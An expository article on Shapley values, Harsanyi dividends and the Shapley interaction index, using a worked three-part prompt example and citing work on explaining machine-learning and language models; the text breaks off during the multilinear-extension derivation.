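# Shapley interaction indices and Harsanyi dividends: how interaction scores average over background coalitions

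## What does it mean to say that factors interact?

The Shapley interaction index and the Harsanyi dividend both measure how much a group of factors adds to an outcome together, beyond what its members add separately. The dividend measures this joint effect when every other factor is absent, while the index averages it over the sets of other factors that may be present. Both measures come from cooperative game theory, which studies what players can achieve in groups and how they might divide the proceeds. Machine learning researchers use them to explain models, treating input features, parts of a prompt or components of a network as the players.

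### From a model to a value function

A factor is anything that an experimenter can switch on or off. To study a model this way, the experimenter picks n factors, decides what "on" and "off" mean for each, and chooses a number to measure in the output. A coalition is a set of factors that are on while the rest are off. The value function v gives the measured number v(S) for each coalition S. There are 2ⁿ coalitions, so v is a table with 2ⁿ entries. All the scores are computed from this table alone.

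*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) sorts 26 explanation methods by three decisions: how the method removes a feature, which behaviour of the model it measures, and how it summarizes the measurements as scores. The first two decisions determine v. Shapley values and interaction scores are ways of summarizing v.

The factors can be almost anything. In *Investigating Linguistic Steering*, Malmqvist (2026) used 100 adjectives that may or may not appear in a prompt, with v equal to 1 if the language model then answers a test question correctly and 0 otherwise. In *Compositional RL* (2026), the factors are whole language models that work on a problem together.

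Turning an adjective "off" means leaving the word out, but it is harder to say what "off" means for an input feature. "On" means the feature's real value in the case under study, but a network that expects an applicant's age needs a number, and no number means "no age". Ren, Zhou and colleagues (2021) point out in *Can We Faithfully Represent Absence States to Compute Shapley Values* that a player in a game is clearly either present or absent, while a variable in a neural network is not. Sarpong and Commey (2026) describe the usual ways to handle this in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*. One is to fix a baseline value, such as zero or the population average. Another is to draw replacement values from a reference set and average the model's output over the draws. A third is to draw replacements only from cases that match the features still on, which respects correlations in the data but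 requires estimating many conditional distributions. The two sampling methods agree only if the features are independent.

The choice of "off" value affects every later score, because v(S) depends on it for every coalition except the full one. Ren and colleagues give the example of a product of two variables. With one baseline, each variable's average contribution is half the output, while with another, one variable's average contribution is minus the whole output and the other's is zero.

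Researchers disagree about whether there is a correct choice of baseline. Ren and colleagues think there is, and they train for a baseline that removes as much as possible of the joint effects involving a variable without creating new ones. Sarpong and Commey hold that scores under different baselines reflect different comparisons and can all be valid. *Beyond Shapley Values* (2025) warns that some value functions give misleading insights, but concedes that there is no ground truth to test them against. Without ground truth, the simplest description of a model is attractive mainly to someone who already expects the model to be simple. It is sensible to state what "off" means next to the scores, especially for a fixed baseline, which *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) classes as highly sensitive to the value chosen.

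### A prompt in three parts

Suppose a prompt has three optional parts. A is a description of the task, B is a worked example, and C is a comment that explains the example. "On" means that the text is in the prompt, "off" that it is missing, and v is the model's score on some test. These numbers are invented, to keep the arithmetic easy:

| Parts switched on | none | A | B | C | A, B | A, C | B, C | A, B, C |
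|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score v | 0 | 10 | 20 | 0 | 50 | 10 | 40 | 60 |

Game theorists usually require v(∅) = 0, where ∅ is the empty coalition. If the bare prompt scores 35, one can meet this requirement by subtracting 35 from every entry. This changes nothing below, because the scores depend only on differences between entries.

Lauziere, Daugherty and Kushner (2026) produced real tables of this kind in *A Regression Framework for Understanding Prompt Component Impact on LLM Performance*. They gave two open models, Mistral-7B and GPT-OSS-20B, the query "3+2=", preceded by one of seven short instruction texts or none, and by any subset of ten solved sums, five of them wrong. Each model processed all 8 × 2¹⁰ = 8,192 prompts. "Off" meant an empty string, and the score came from the probability of "5" as the next token. Regressions with one term per prompt part and no terms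 for combinations explained 72% of the variation for Mistral-7B and 77% for GPT-OSS-20B. Much of the rest presumably comes from combinations, since a score computed from token probabilities has no sampling noise.

### Marginal contributions and what changes them

The marginal contribution of a factor i to a coalition T that lacks it is the change in the output when i comes on:

Δ_i v(T) = v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T)

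For A in the example, this is 10 on the empty prompt, 30 when B is already there, 10 when C is there, and 20 when both are. So the task description is worth more next to the worked example. The increase from 10 to 30 is the interaction between A and B, and one gets the same figure from B's side, where the contribution goes from 20 to 40. Written out for any two factors i and j, it is

Δ_ij v(T) = v(T ∪ {i, j}) − v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T ∪ {j}) + v(T)

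Here T is the background coalition, or context, meaning the other factors that are on while one measures the pair. The result is positive when each factor raises the other's contribution, as complements do, and negative when each lowers it, which is typical of factors that do the same job.

With C off, A and B gain 50 − 10 − 20 + 0 = 20 jointly. With C on, they gain 60 − 10 − 40 + 0 = 10. Nothing about A or B has changed between the two sums, and both sums are right. It follows that there is no such thing as *the* interaction between A and B in this table, only an interaction against a given background. (One can average the 20 and the 10, and the Shapley interaction index does so.)

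Comparing v(AB) with v(A) + v(B) is not enough to show how two factors interact. Fujimoto, Kojadinovic and Marichal explain in *Axiomatic characterizations of probabilistic and cardinal-probabilistic interaction indices* that one also has to see what happens when i, j and the pair join other coalitions. For example, with B off, the joint gain of A and C is 10 − 10 − 0 + 0 = 0, and they look independent. With B on, it is 60 − 50 − 40 + 20 = −10. Added to the worked example (B) one at a time, the task description (A) brings 30 points and the comment (C) brings 20, but together they bring only 40. A pair has two possible backgrounds when there are three factors, and 2⁸ = 256 when there are ten.

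For larger groups the construction repeats itself. The discrete derivative Δ_S v(T) is the joint effect of switching on all of S on top of T, after one has removed the effects of its smaller subsets. To get it, take the derivative for S without one member i, and ask how much it changes when i comes on. Multiplied out, this gives an alternating sum:

Δ_S v(T) = Σ_{L ⊆ S} (−1)^(|S| − |L|) · v(T ∪ L)

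The sum runs over all subsets L of S, and |S| is the number of factors in S, also known as the order of the interaction. An entry has a plus sign if an even number of S's members are off, and a minus sign if the number is odd. For all three parts of the prompt, on an empty background, the sum is

60 − 50 − 10 − 40 + 10 + 20 + 0 − 0 = −10

This −10 is also the change in the interaction between A and B when C is switched on, from 20 to 10. The other pairs give the same figure. Switching on B changes the interaction between A and C from 0 to −10, and switching on A changes the interaction between B and C from 20 to 10.

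Fujimoto and colleagues stress that a derivative of zero, Δ_S v(T) = 0, rules out a simultaneous interaction among all the members of S in the presence of T, but not interactions among some of them. For example, three factors can have a third-order derivative of zero while every pair among them interacts strongly.

### One score per factor

Most explanations of models stop short of interactions and report a single number for each factor, very often the Shapley value. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, describes it as a player's expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random. Put the factors in a random order, switch them on one after another, and note how much the output changes when factor i comes on. The average of that change over all n! orders is i's Shapley value, φ_i. Three factors have six orders:

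| Order of switching on | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 10 | 40 | 10 |
| A, C, B | 10 | 50 | 0 |
| B, A, C | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| B, C, A | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| C, A, B | 10 | 50 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 20 | 40 | 0 |
| Average | 16.67 | 36.67 | 6.67 |

Some of these entries repeat, because a factor's contribution depends on which factors came before it and not on their sequence. For a given set T of predecessors, there are |T|! ways to arrange T and (n − |T| − 1)! ways to arrange the factors that come after i. Grouping the orders accordingly gives the formula that most papers print:

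φ_i = Σ_{T ⊆ N∖{i}} [ |T|! (n − |T| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T) ]

N is the set of all factors. When n = 3, the weight is 1/3 for the empty background, 1/6 for each background of one factor, and 1/3 for the background of two factors. The weighted sum for A is 10/3 + 30/6 + 10/6 + 20/3 = 16.67, as in the table.

Much of the Shapley value's standing rests on a theorem that Shapley proved in 1953. Exactly one rule for scoring single factors satisfies these four axioms, and it is the formula above:

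- Linearity: if one value function is a weighted sum of two others, its scores are the same weighted sum of theirs.
- Symmetry: two factors that make the same difference to every coalition containing neither have equal scores.
- Dummy: a factor that never changes the output has a score of zero.
- Efficiency: the scores sum to v(N) − v(∅), which is 60 in the example.

If turning a factor "off" means replacing its value with values from a set of reference cases, then v is the average of the value functions for each reference case alone. Because Shapley values are linear in v, they are the averages of the Shapley values for each reference case, as *QuadraSHAP* (2026) notes.

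However, a Shapley value cannot show whether a factor acts alone or through others. In Shapley's glove market with two people, one owns a right glove and the other a left glove. A pair sells for a dollar, and a single glove is worthless. Each person's Shapley value is 50 cents, although neither could earn anything alone. Two people who could each earn 50 cents independently would have the same Shapley values.

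Part C of the prompt is in a similar position. It adds nothing to the empty prompt or to A alone. Its 6.67 points come entirely from coalitions that contain B, which makes sense because C is a comment on a worked example. A second prompt could have the same Shapley values and no interactions at all, if A always added 16.67 points, B 36.67 and C 6.67, regardless of which other parts are included. Someone who saw only these three scores and cut B to save space would expect to keep C's 6.67 points. That is correct for the second prompt, but in the first, C adds nothing once B is gone.

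Choosing different weights would not fix this. With v(∅) fixed at zero, a table for three factors holds seven free numbers, which one score per factor reduces to three. For ten factors, 1,023 numbers are reduced to ten. Very different tables therefore inevitably get the same scores. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) describes the inability to assess synergies or redundancies as a limitation of Shapley values. In *Faith-Shap*, Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022) give the example of a text, where one may want a score for a phrase as well as for each of its words.

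Malmqvist could not tell from the original Shapley values whether two adjectives affected each other, and had to keep one fixed in the prompt, recompute the Shapley value of the other, and compare it with the original. The differences were large for OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini. Some adjectives amplified the effect of others, some dampened it, and some reversed its sign.

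## What is a Harsanyi dividend, and how do Shapley values come from it?

Every non-empty group of factors S has a Harsanyi dividend, m(S). It is the amount that the factors in S add jointly, beyond what the smaller groups inside S add, when every factor outside S is off. A dividend can be positive, negative or zero. The seven dividends for the three-part prompt can reproduce the seven free numbers in its table, which its three Shapley values cannot do.

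### Two ways to compute a dividend

One definition works upwards from the smallest groups. Take v(∅) = 0 and m(∅) = 0. The dividend of any other group S is its output minus the dividends of all its proper subsets, meaning all subsets except S itself:

m(S) = v(S) − Σ_{T ⊊ S} m(T)

For a single factor there is nothing to subtract, so m(i) = v(i). Dehez (2015), in *On Harsanyi Dividends and Asymmetric Values*, writes out the next two steps:

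m(ij) = v(ij) − v(i) − v(j)

m(ijk) = v(ijk) − v(ij) − v(ik) − v(jk) + v(i) + v(j) + v(k)

For the prompt with a task description (A), a worked example (B) and a comment on the example (C), the recursion gives:

| Group S | Score v(S) | Dividends of smaller groups inside S | Dividend m(S) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | none | 10 |
| B | 20 | none | 20 |
| C | 0 | none | 0 |
| A, B | 50 | 10 + 20 | 20 |
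| A, C | 10 | 10 + 0 | 0 |
| B, C | 40 | 20 + 0 | 20 |
| A, B, C | 60 | 10 + 20 + 0 + 20 + 0 + 20 | −10 |

The dividend in the last row is −10 because the dividends of the single parts and the pairs add up to 70, and the full prompt scores 10 less than that. It does not mean that the three parts do badly together, since the full prompt has the highest score in the table.

The other definition skips the recursion and goes straight to the measured scores:

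m(S) = Σ_{T ⊆ S} (−1)^(|S| − |T|) · v(T)

The Harsanyi dividend of S is the discrete derivative of S on an empty background, Δ_S v(∅), so the dividends are the same as the earlier figures, 20 for A and B and −10 for all three parts.

To see that the two definitions agree, move the sum in the recursion to the other side. It then says that the dividends of all subsets of S, including S itself, add up to v(S):

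v(S) = Σ_{T ⊆ S} m(T)

Only one set of dividends can satisfy this equation for every S, because it fixes the dividends of single factors first, then those of pairs, and so on upwards. We therefore only need to check that the alternating sums satisfy it. If we replace each m(T) on the right by its alternating sum, v(L) appears once for every T that contains L and is contained in S. It has a plus sign if T has an even number of factors more than L, and a minus sign if the number is odd. When L is smaller than S, we can choose a factor that is in S but not in L. Adding it to T, or removing it if T already has it, pairs each plus sign with a minus sign, so v(L) cancels. Only v(S) remains, and it occurs once.

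Adding the dividends therefore recovers the scores. The full prompt scores 10 + 20 + 0 + 20 + 0 + 20 − 10 = 60, and the prompt with only B and C scores 20 + 0 + 20 = 40.

Mathematicians call this step Möbius inversion, and the dividends have different names in different fields. Grabisch, Marichal and Roubens list several in *Equivalent Representations of Set Functions*. In combinatorics, m is the Möbius transform of v. In evidence theory, which deals with degrees of belief, v(S) is the belief that the truth lies somewhere in the set S, and m(S) is the "mass" that the evidence gives to S as a whole without favouring any smaller part of it. Unlike dividends, masses cannot be negative. Neural network researchers mostly use the term "Harsanyi interaction".

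### Reading a dividend as an AND

By the addition rule, a group's dividend counts towards the output only if every member of the group is on. *HarsanyiNet* (Chen, Lou and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a face detector that responds to an eye, a nose and a mouth appearing together. *Towards Attributions of Input Variables in a Coalition* (Zheng, Deng and colleagues, 2023) uses the phrase "raining cats and dogs", which stops meaning heavy rain when any of its words is missing. Chen and colleagues write that masking a part makes the interaction zero. Strictly speaking, the dividend is a fixed number, and only its contribution to the output drops to zero.

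One can also write the AND as a product. Let x_A be 1 if A is on and 0 if it is off, and likewise for B and C. The whole table for the prompt then fits into one line:

v = 10·x_A + 20·x_B + 20·x_A·x_B + 20·x_B·x_C − 10·x_A·x_B·x_C

Each product is 1 if all its factors are on and 0 otherwise. Every table has exactly one such polynomial, as Grabisch and colleagues explain, and its coefficients are the dividends.

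Every term of the polynomial that contains C also contains B, which cannot be seen from C's Shapley value of 6.67. Dehez calls a player i necessary for a player j if j adds nothing to any coalition without i. Every group that contains j but not i then has a dividend of zero. Here the worked example (B) is necessary for the comment (C), so m(C) and m(AC) are zero. A factor never changes any output if and only if every group it belongs to has a dividend of zero. Such a factor also has a Shapley value of zero, but so can a factor that does change outputs, because its positive and negative contributions can cancel.

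Any table of outputs can be written this way, so writing a model's output like this doesn't show that the model contains AND patterns. Suppose a classifier uses an OR rule: it gives a film review a "negative" score of 1 if at least one of the words "boring" and "disappointing" is present, and 0 if neither is. The dividends are 1 for each word and −1 for the pair, where the −1 only corrects for counting the same effect twice. With ten such words, all 1,023 non-empty groups have a dividend of 1 or −1, although the rule is still a simple OR.

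Zheng and colleagues allow for this by using OR terms alongside the AND terms. They divide the output for each masked input into two parts, explain one part by ANDs and the other by ORs, and adjust the division so that the absolute sizes of all the terms have the smallest possible sum. The ten-word rule then needs just one OR term. So the number of interactions that one finds depends partly on the kinds of term one allows. (Whether trained networks have only a few sizeable dividends is a separate, empirical question.)

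### Unanimity games as building blocks

The value function that corresponds to a single AND is a unanimity game. For a non-empty group S, the unanimity game u_S gives 1 to every coalition that contains all of S and 0 to every other coalition. The addition rule says that any value function is a sum of unanimity games, each multiplied by a dividend:

v = Σ_{S ⊆ N, S ≠ ∅} m(S) · u_S

For the prompt, five of the seven dividends are not zero, so five building blocks are enough:

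| Block | A | B | C | A, B | A, C | B, C | A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 · u_A | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 20 · u_B | 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| 20 · u_AB | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| 20 · u_BC | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| −10 · u_ABC | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −10 |
| Sum = v | 10 | 20 | 0 | 50 | 10 | 40 | 60 |

For n factors there are 2ⁿ − 1 unanimity games, as many as the table has free entries. These games form a basis, so every table v is a weighted sum of them in exactly one way. The dividends are the weights, or the coordinates of v in that basis, so the table and the dividends determine each other. Dehez credits the basis result to Shapley's 1953 paper.

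The basis is useful because many scores are linear in v, so their values on the unanimity games determine their values on any table.

### From dividends to Shapley values

Take the unanimity game u_S and switch the factors on in a random order. The output stays at 0 until the last member of S comes on, and then it jumps to 1. Every member of S is equally likely to be the last, so each has a Shapley value of 1/|S|. Factors outside S never change the output and get 0. Since Shapley values are linear in v, one can multiply these results by the dividends and add them up:

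φ_i = Σ_{S ∋ i} m(S) / |S|

The sum runs over all groups S that contain i. In words, each dividend goes to the members of its group in equal shares, and a factor's Shapley value is the total of its shares. For the prompt:

| Dividend | Share of A | Share of B | Share of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 10 | 10 | – | – |
| B: 20 | – | 20 | – |
| C: 0 | – | – | 0 |
| A, B: 20 | 10 | 10 | – |
| A, C: 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
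| B, C: 20 | – | 10 | 10 |
| A, B, C: −10 | −3.33 | −3.33 | −3.33 |
| Shapley value | 16.67 | 36.67 | 6.67 |

These values match those from the six orders, and the table also shows how each one is made up. The comment's 6.67 points are half of its joint dividend with the worked example, minus a third of the shortfall among all three parts.

The same argument proves that the four axioms allow only one rule. In a unanimity game, the dummy axiom gives outsiders zero, symmetry gives all members the same score, and efficiency makes the scores sum to 1, so each member gets 1/|S|. Linearity then extends the result to every table.

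Shapley values can be computed from a single number per coalition, P(S), which Hart (1994), in *The Harsanyi Value*, calls the potential. Each member of S gets the amount by which P(S) would fall if that member left. Only one choice of P, starting with P(∅) = 0, makes these amounts add up to v(S) in every coalition. For the full set of factors, the amounts are the Shapley values. This is because P(S) is the sum of m(T)/|T| over all nonempty subsets T of S, so it contains one member's share of each dividend. If factor i leaves, P falls by the shares from groups containing i, which add up to i's Shapley value. In the example, P is 46.67 for the full prompt and 40 without C, and the difference is C's Shapley value of 6.67.

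Chen and colleagues designed a type of neural network around the equal-shares formula. Each hidden neuron depends on a certain set of input variables and outputs zero if any of them is masked. The network does this by setting a neuron to zero whenever any earlier neuron that feeds into it is zero. Each neuron is then a unanimity game multiplied by the neuron's activation, and the network's output is a weighted sum of all the neurons. To find a variable's Shapley value, one multiplies the activation of each neuron that depends on it by that neuron's output weight, divides by the number of variables the neuron depends on, and adds up the results. A single run of the network supplies all the activations. The method works only for networks with this design, so it does not give Shapley values for an ordinary network that is already trained.

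### Why equal shares?

Shapley proposed his value in 1953, and John Harsanyi introduced dividends in 1959. According to Dehez, Harsanyi showed that dividing every dividend equally within its coalition gives the Shapley value. Harsanyi was interested in bargaining, and in a 1963 paper he studied games in which players cannot simply pay one another, so a coalition has a range of possible outcomes for its members rather than a single total to divide.

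In Hart's statement, the 1963 solution assigns a weight to each player and a number to each coalition. A player's payoff times the player's weight equals the sum of the numbers of all the coalitions the player belongs to, so every member gets the same weighted amount from a given coalition. If payments are possible, the weights are equal and the payoffs in S must sum to v(S). The number for a coalition T is counted |T| times in that sum, once for each member, so it must be m(T)/|T|.

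Splitting each dividend equally is a choice, and other splits can give very different allocations. Dehez calls the set of allocations from all possible splits the "Harsanyi set". For the prompt, C could get anything from −10 to 20, depending on its shares of the 20 for B and C and the −10 for all three parts. *The proportional Shapley value and an application* (Béal, Ferrières and colleagues, 2016) splits each dividend in proportion to what each player is worth alone. Under that rule, a part that scores almost nothing by itself, like the comment, would get almost nothing from the dividend it shares with the worked example.

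Equal shares make sense for explaining a model. The joint 20 points of B and C appear only when both are on, so nothing about this dividend favours B. B's own dividend already includes the 20 points B is worth alone, and using them again to divide the joint 20 would count them twice. Someone may have reasons from outside the table for dividing the points unequally, for example that the comment took a lot of work to write, but these are not facts about the model.

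Equal shares make Shapley values depend on what counts as one factor. Zheng and colleagues discuss this for text, where one person may treat "raining" as a single word and another as the two tokens "rain" and "-ing". The word's Shapley value need not equal the sum of the tokens' values. The same happens with the prompt if we treat the worked example and its comment as a single part. The scores are then 10 for A, 40 for the merged part and 60 for both, which gives Shapley values of 15 and 45. Before the merger, the Shapley values of B and C added up to 43.33.

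The difference here comes entirely from the −10 dividend for all three parts. B and C together bore two of its three shares before the merger, and now they bear one of two. The dividend of A and B still splits 10 to 10, so it doesn't contribute to the difference, although Zheng and colleagues trace such conflicts to interactions of this kind, which involve some members of the merged group but not all of them.

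The explanation by Zheng and colleagues fits a different comparison, between the sum of the members' Shapley values and a score they define for the whole group S. This score adds up the dividends of every group T that contains S, each multiplied by |S|/|T|. For B and C it is 20 − 6.67 = 13.33. It leaves out the 20 points that B adds alone and B's share of what it adds with A. The score therefore measures what B and C add as a pair, not the 50 points the prompt would lose without them.

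### Every other factor is off

A dividend measures a group's joint effect on the empty background, where all other factors are off. A and C, for example, have a joint dividend of 0, although they interact when B is on. The joint effect of a group S on another background is the dividend of S plus the dividends of all larger groups that consist of S and factors from that background. For A and C with B on, this is 0 − 10 = −10.

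The same goes for deciding what to cut from a finished prompt. B has a dividend of 20, but removing B from the full prompt loses 20 + 20 + 20 − 10 = 50 points, because it removes every dividend that involves B.

For input features, the empty background may be artificial. To compute the dividend of an eye and a nose in a photograph, one runs the model on images with everything masked except the eye, the nose or both. The output for the complete photograph enters only one dividend, that of the full set of factors. With ten factors, the other 1,022 dividends are computed entirely from inputs with at least one part missing. The dividends of small groups are computed from inputs with nearly everything missing, so they depend heavily on the choice of "off" value.

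Fujimoto and colleagues' general interaction index averages Δ_S v(T) over all background coalitions T, with weights that sum to 1. They treat the dividend as the extreme case that puts all the weight on T = ∅.

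## How does the Shapley interaction index average over background coalitions?

The Shapley interaction index I(S) averages the joint effect of a group S over every background, meaning every set of other factors, and gives each background size the same total weight. For the task description (A) and the worked example (B), the joint effect is 20 points without the comment (C) and 10 with it, so their index is the average, 15.

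### Drawing a background in two steps

Let s be the number of factors in S and t the number in the background T. Grabisch and colleagues define the index as

I(S) = Σ_{T ⊆ N∖S} [ t! (n − s − t)! / (n − s + 1)! ] · Δ_S v(T)

The weights are the probabilities of drawing each background in a two-step random draw. There are n − s factors outside S, so a background can have any size t from 0 to n − s. We first pick a size, each with probability 1/(n − s + 1), and then pick one of the sets of that size with equal probability. There are (n − s)! / (t! (n − s − t)!) sets of size t, and dividing 1/(n − s + 1) by this number gives the weight in the formula. The index is the expected joint effect over this draw.

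With ten factors, a pair has eight factors outside it and 256 possible backgrounds:

| Background size | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of backgrounds | 1 | 8 | 28 | 56 | 70 | 56 | 28 | 8 | 1 |
| Weight of each | 1/9 | 1/72 | 1/252 | 1/504 | 1/630 | 1/504 | 1/252 | 1/72 | 1/9 |

Each column has a total weight of 1/9, but individual backgrounds have different weights. The empty background and the background with every other factor on each have 70 times the weight of any single background of four factors.

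In the film-review classifier with the ten-word OR rule, any two of the words have a dividend of −1. If any of the other eight words is present, the output is already 1 and the pair has no joint effect. Only the empty background, one of 256, therefore contributes, but it has a weight of 1/9, so the pair's index is −1/9.

For a single factor, s is 1 and the weight becomes t! (n − 1 − t)! / n!, which is the weight in the Shapley value. The joint effect of a single factor is its marginal contribution, so I(i) = φ_i. For the group of all n factors, the only background coalition is the empty one, so the index equals the group's dividend.

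The random-order interpretation of the Shapley value also extends to the interaction index. The members of S are joined into a single block, which is shuffled with the n − s other factors, and T is the set of factors that come before the block. Of the (n − s + 1)! possible orders, t! (n − s − t)! have exactly the set T in front. Grabisch and Roubens derive the same correspondence in *An axiomatic approach to the concept of interaction among players*, showing that the weights for a group of s among n factors are those of one factor among n − s + 1.

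When a block comes on, only the rise in the score beyond what its parts add separately goes into the average. If A and B come on together before C, the score rises by 50. Separately, they add 10 and 20, so the remaining 20 goes into the average.

### The indices for the prompt

Each pair in the prompt leaves one part outside, which is off in half of the draws and on in the other half:

| Group | Joint effect on each background | Index |
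|---|---|---|
| A, B | 20 with C off, 10 with C on | 15 |
| B, C | 20 with A off, 10 with A on | 15 |
| A, C | 0 with B off, −10 with B on | −5 |
| A, B, C | −10 (no other parts) | −10 |

The task description and the comment have a dividend of 0 but an index of −5. Their interaction is 0 without the worked example (B) and −10 with it, and B is present in half of the draws. No prompt has an interaction of −5, and someone who knows that B will stay in the prompt should use −10.

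One can also compute the index of a pair from Shapley values. If B is always on, A adds 30 points without C and 20 with it, so A's Shapley value among the two remaining parts, A and C, is 25. If B is always off, A adds 10 points with or without C, so its Shapley value is 10. The index of A and B is the difference between these two values, 15.

Grabisch and Roubens state this rule for groups of any size. For any member j of S, I(S) is the index of the rest of S computed with j always on, minus the same index computed with j always off. This works because Δ_S v(T) is the joint effect of the other members with j minus their joint effect without j, and each background T has the same weight in all three averages.

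Malmqvist's test comes close to this. It keeps one adjective in every prompt and looks at how another's Shapley value changes. However, the original value comes from a mix of prompts with and without the first adjective, so for A and B the comparison gives 25 − 16.67 = 8.33 instead of 15. The index instead compares against prompts that never contain the first adjective.

Grabisch and Roubens also give an equivalent rule for pairs, which treats the two factors as one. Merged, A and B add 50 points without C and 60 with it, so the merged factor's Shapley value is 55. A's Shapley value is 10 when B is removed, and B's is 30 when A is removed. The index is again 15 points, the merged factor's value minus the sum of these two (55 − 40).

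### From joint effects to dividends

The index has a second formula, which uses only dividends. It follows in three steps.

We can write each joint effect Δ_S v(T) in terms of dividends. Any table v is a sum of unanimity games, each multiplied by its dividend, and Δ_S v(T) is linear in v. So we only need to find the joint effect of S in a single unanimity game u_U, the game that gives 1 if all of U is on and 0 otherwise.

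If U lacks a member of S, switching that member on never changes the output, and the joint effect is zero. If U contains all of S, the output stays at 0 until every member of S is on. Then at most one term in the alternating sum differs from zero, namely the one for T ∪ S. It is 1 if U lies inside T ∪ S, and 0 if U needs some factor that is still off. The joint effect of S therefore picks up the dividends of exactly those groups that consist of S and some set L of background factors:

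Δ_S v(T) = Σ_{L ⊆ T} m(S ∪ L)

For B and C with A on, this gives 20 − 10 = 10, as in the table.

The sum Δ_S v(T) is the dividend that S would have if T were always on. If T stays on and only the remaining factors can be switched, the value function becomes v(T ∪ K) − v(T) for each set K of remaining factors. The dividend of S under this new function is the alternating sum of v(T ∪ L) over all subsets L of S, because the constant v(T) cancels, and this sum equals Δ_S v(T). So S has one dividend for each background T, and the index is the average of these dividends.

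We can find how often L lies inside the background by giving S a random time x and each outside factor its own random time. All times are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and an outside factor is on if its time is earlier than x. This is easier than adding up the weights of all backgrounds that contain L, as Grabisch and colleagues do.

For a given x, each outside factor is then on with probability x, independently of the others. A particular background T of size t has probability x^t · (1 − x)^(n−s−t). Averaging over x gives

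∫₀¹ x^t (1 − x)^(n−s−t) dx = t! (n − s − t)! / (n − s + 1)!

This is the weight of T in the index. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that every interaction index in a broad family comes from an integral of this kind, with different distributions of x. The weight also makes sense without the integral, because sorting the random times puts S and the outside factors in a random order.

L lies inside the background if S has a later time than every member of L. Each of these |L| + 1 times is equally likely to be the latest, so the probability is 1/(|L| + 1). A single outside factor is therefore on half the time, and two outside factors are both on a third of the time. With separate coin flips, both would be on a quarter of the time. They are on together more often here because they share the same x.

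**Combine the two results.** The dividend m(S ∪ L) contributes to the joint effect whenever L is inside the background, and to the average in proportion to how often that happens:

I(S) = Σ_{L ⊆ N∖S} m(S ∪ L) / (|L| + 1)

If we write U for S ∪ L, this becomes

I(S) = Σ_{U ⊇ S} m(U) / (|U| − |S| + 1)

The sum runs over S and all larger groups that contain it. For the prompt:

| Group | Calculation from the dividends | Index |
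|---|---|---|
| A, B | 20 − 10/2 | 15 |
| B, C | 20 − 10/2 | 15 |
| A, C | 0 − 10/2 | −5 |
| A, B, C | −10 | −10 |

For a single factor, the denominator is |U|, so the formula splits each dividend equally among the members of its group. Fujimoto and colleagues extend this reading to larger groups by treating S as a single representative. The dividend of A, B and C, which is −10, is then split equally between the pair AB and C, so the pair's share is −5.

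The number of factors, n, does not appear in the dividend formula, although it affects every weight in the definition. Suppose we add a fourth part, D, to the prompt that never changes the score. A and B now have four backgrounds: none, C, D, and C with D. Their weights are 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3, and the joint effects are 20, 10, 20 and 10, so the weighted average is still 15. Including a factor that has no effect therefore requires more evaluations but does not change the other interaction scores.

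The first version of the formula in Marichal and Roubens, *The Chaining Interaction Index among Players in Cooperative Games*, has a misprint in the denominator, with |U| + |S| − 1 in place of |U| − |S| + 1. A later version in the same paper is correct. The two expressions are equal for single factors, so checking the formula against Shapley values would not reveal the mistake. For A and B, the misprint gives 4.17 instead of 15.

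### The index is not an average of the original dividends

The dividend formula is a weighted sum of the dividends of S and the larger groups that contain it, not a weighted average, because the weights 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on do not sum to one. *Tractable Shapley Values and Interactions via Tensor Networks* (Heidari, Li and Rabusseau, 2026) gives a correct formula for single factors, but describes it as an average when it says that the Shapley value "averages all interaction terms" involving a feature.

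The index for A and B gives a weight of 1 to their own dividend and 1/2 to the dividend of all three parts. These weights add up to 1.5, so the index is a weighted sum of the dividends, not an average of them. For example, if the dividend of all three were 20 instead of −10, both dividends would be 20, and any average of them would also be 20. The joint effect of A and B would be 20 with C off and 40 with C on, so their index would be 30.

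Each weight is the probability that its dividend counts, and more than one dividend can count on the same background. The dividend of A and B counts on every background, because no other part has to be on. When C is on, the dividend of all three parts is added to it.

The total weight grows quickly with the number of factors. For a group of s factors, the total is (2^(n−s+1) − 1) / (n − s + 1), which is about 56.8 for a pair among ten factors. The pair's own dividend has a weight of 1. The eight groups of three that contain the pair have a combined weight of 4, and the 70 groups of six have 14. If the pair's dividend is 20 and each of the 255 larger groups that contain it has a dividend of 1, the index is about 75.8.

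Small dividends of large groups can therefore matter more to the index than the dividend of the group being scored. The calculation is still correct, because the joint effect of the pair is 20 + 255 = 275 when all eight other factors are on, and the index is supposed to take such backgrounds into account. Even if the dividend of each large group looks negligible, that is not enough to justify estimating an index from the dividends of small groups alone.

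### The index as an integral

The random probability x also leads to a form of the index that uses calculus. *Multilinear Extensions of Games* (Owen, 1972) extends the value function v from factors that are on or off to variables between 0 and 1. This multilinear extension, g, is linear in each variable separately and equals v when every variable is 0 or 1. *TN-SHAP-G* (Heidari and Rabusseau, 2026) explains g as the expected output when each factor is on independently, with a probability equal to its variable.

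For the prompt, let a, b and c be the probabilities that A, B and C are on. The extension is the polynomial with the dividends as coefficients:

g(a, b, c) = 10a + 20b + 20ab + 20bc − 10abc

If each part is on with probability 1/2, the expected score is 23.75, the plain average of the eight scores in the table.

Since g is linear in a, its derivative with respect to a is the difference between its values at a = 1 and a = 0. This is the expected marginal contribution of A. Differentiating again with respect to b gives the expected joint effect of A and B:

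∂²g / ∂a∂b = 20 − 10c

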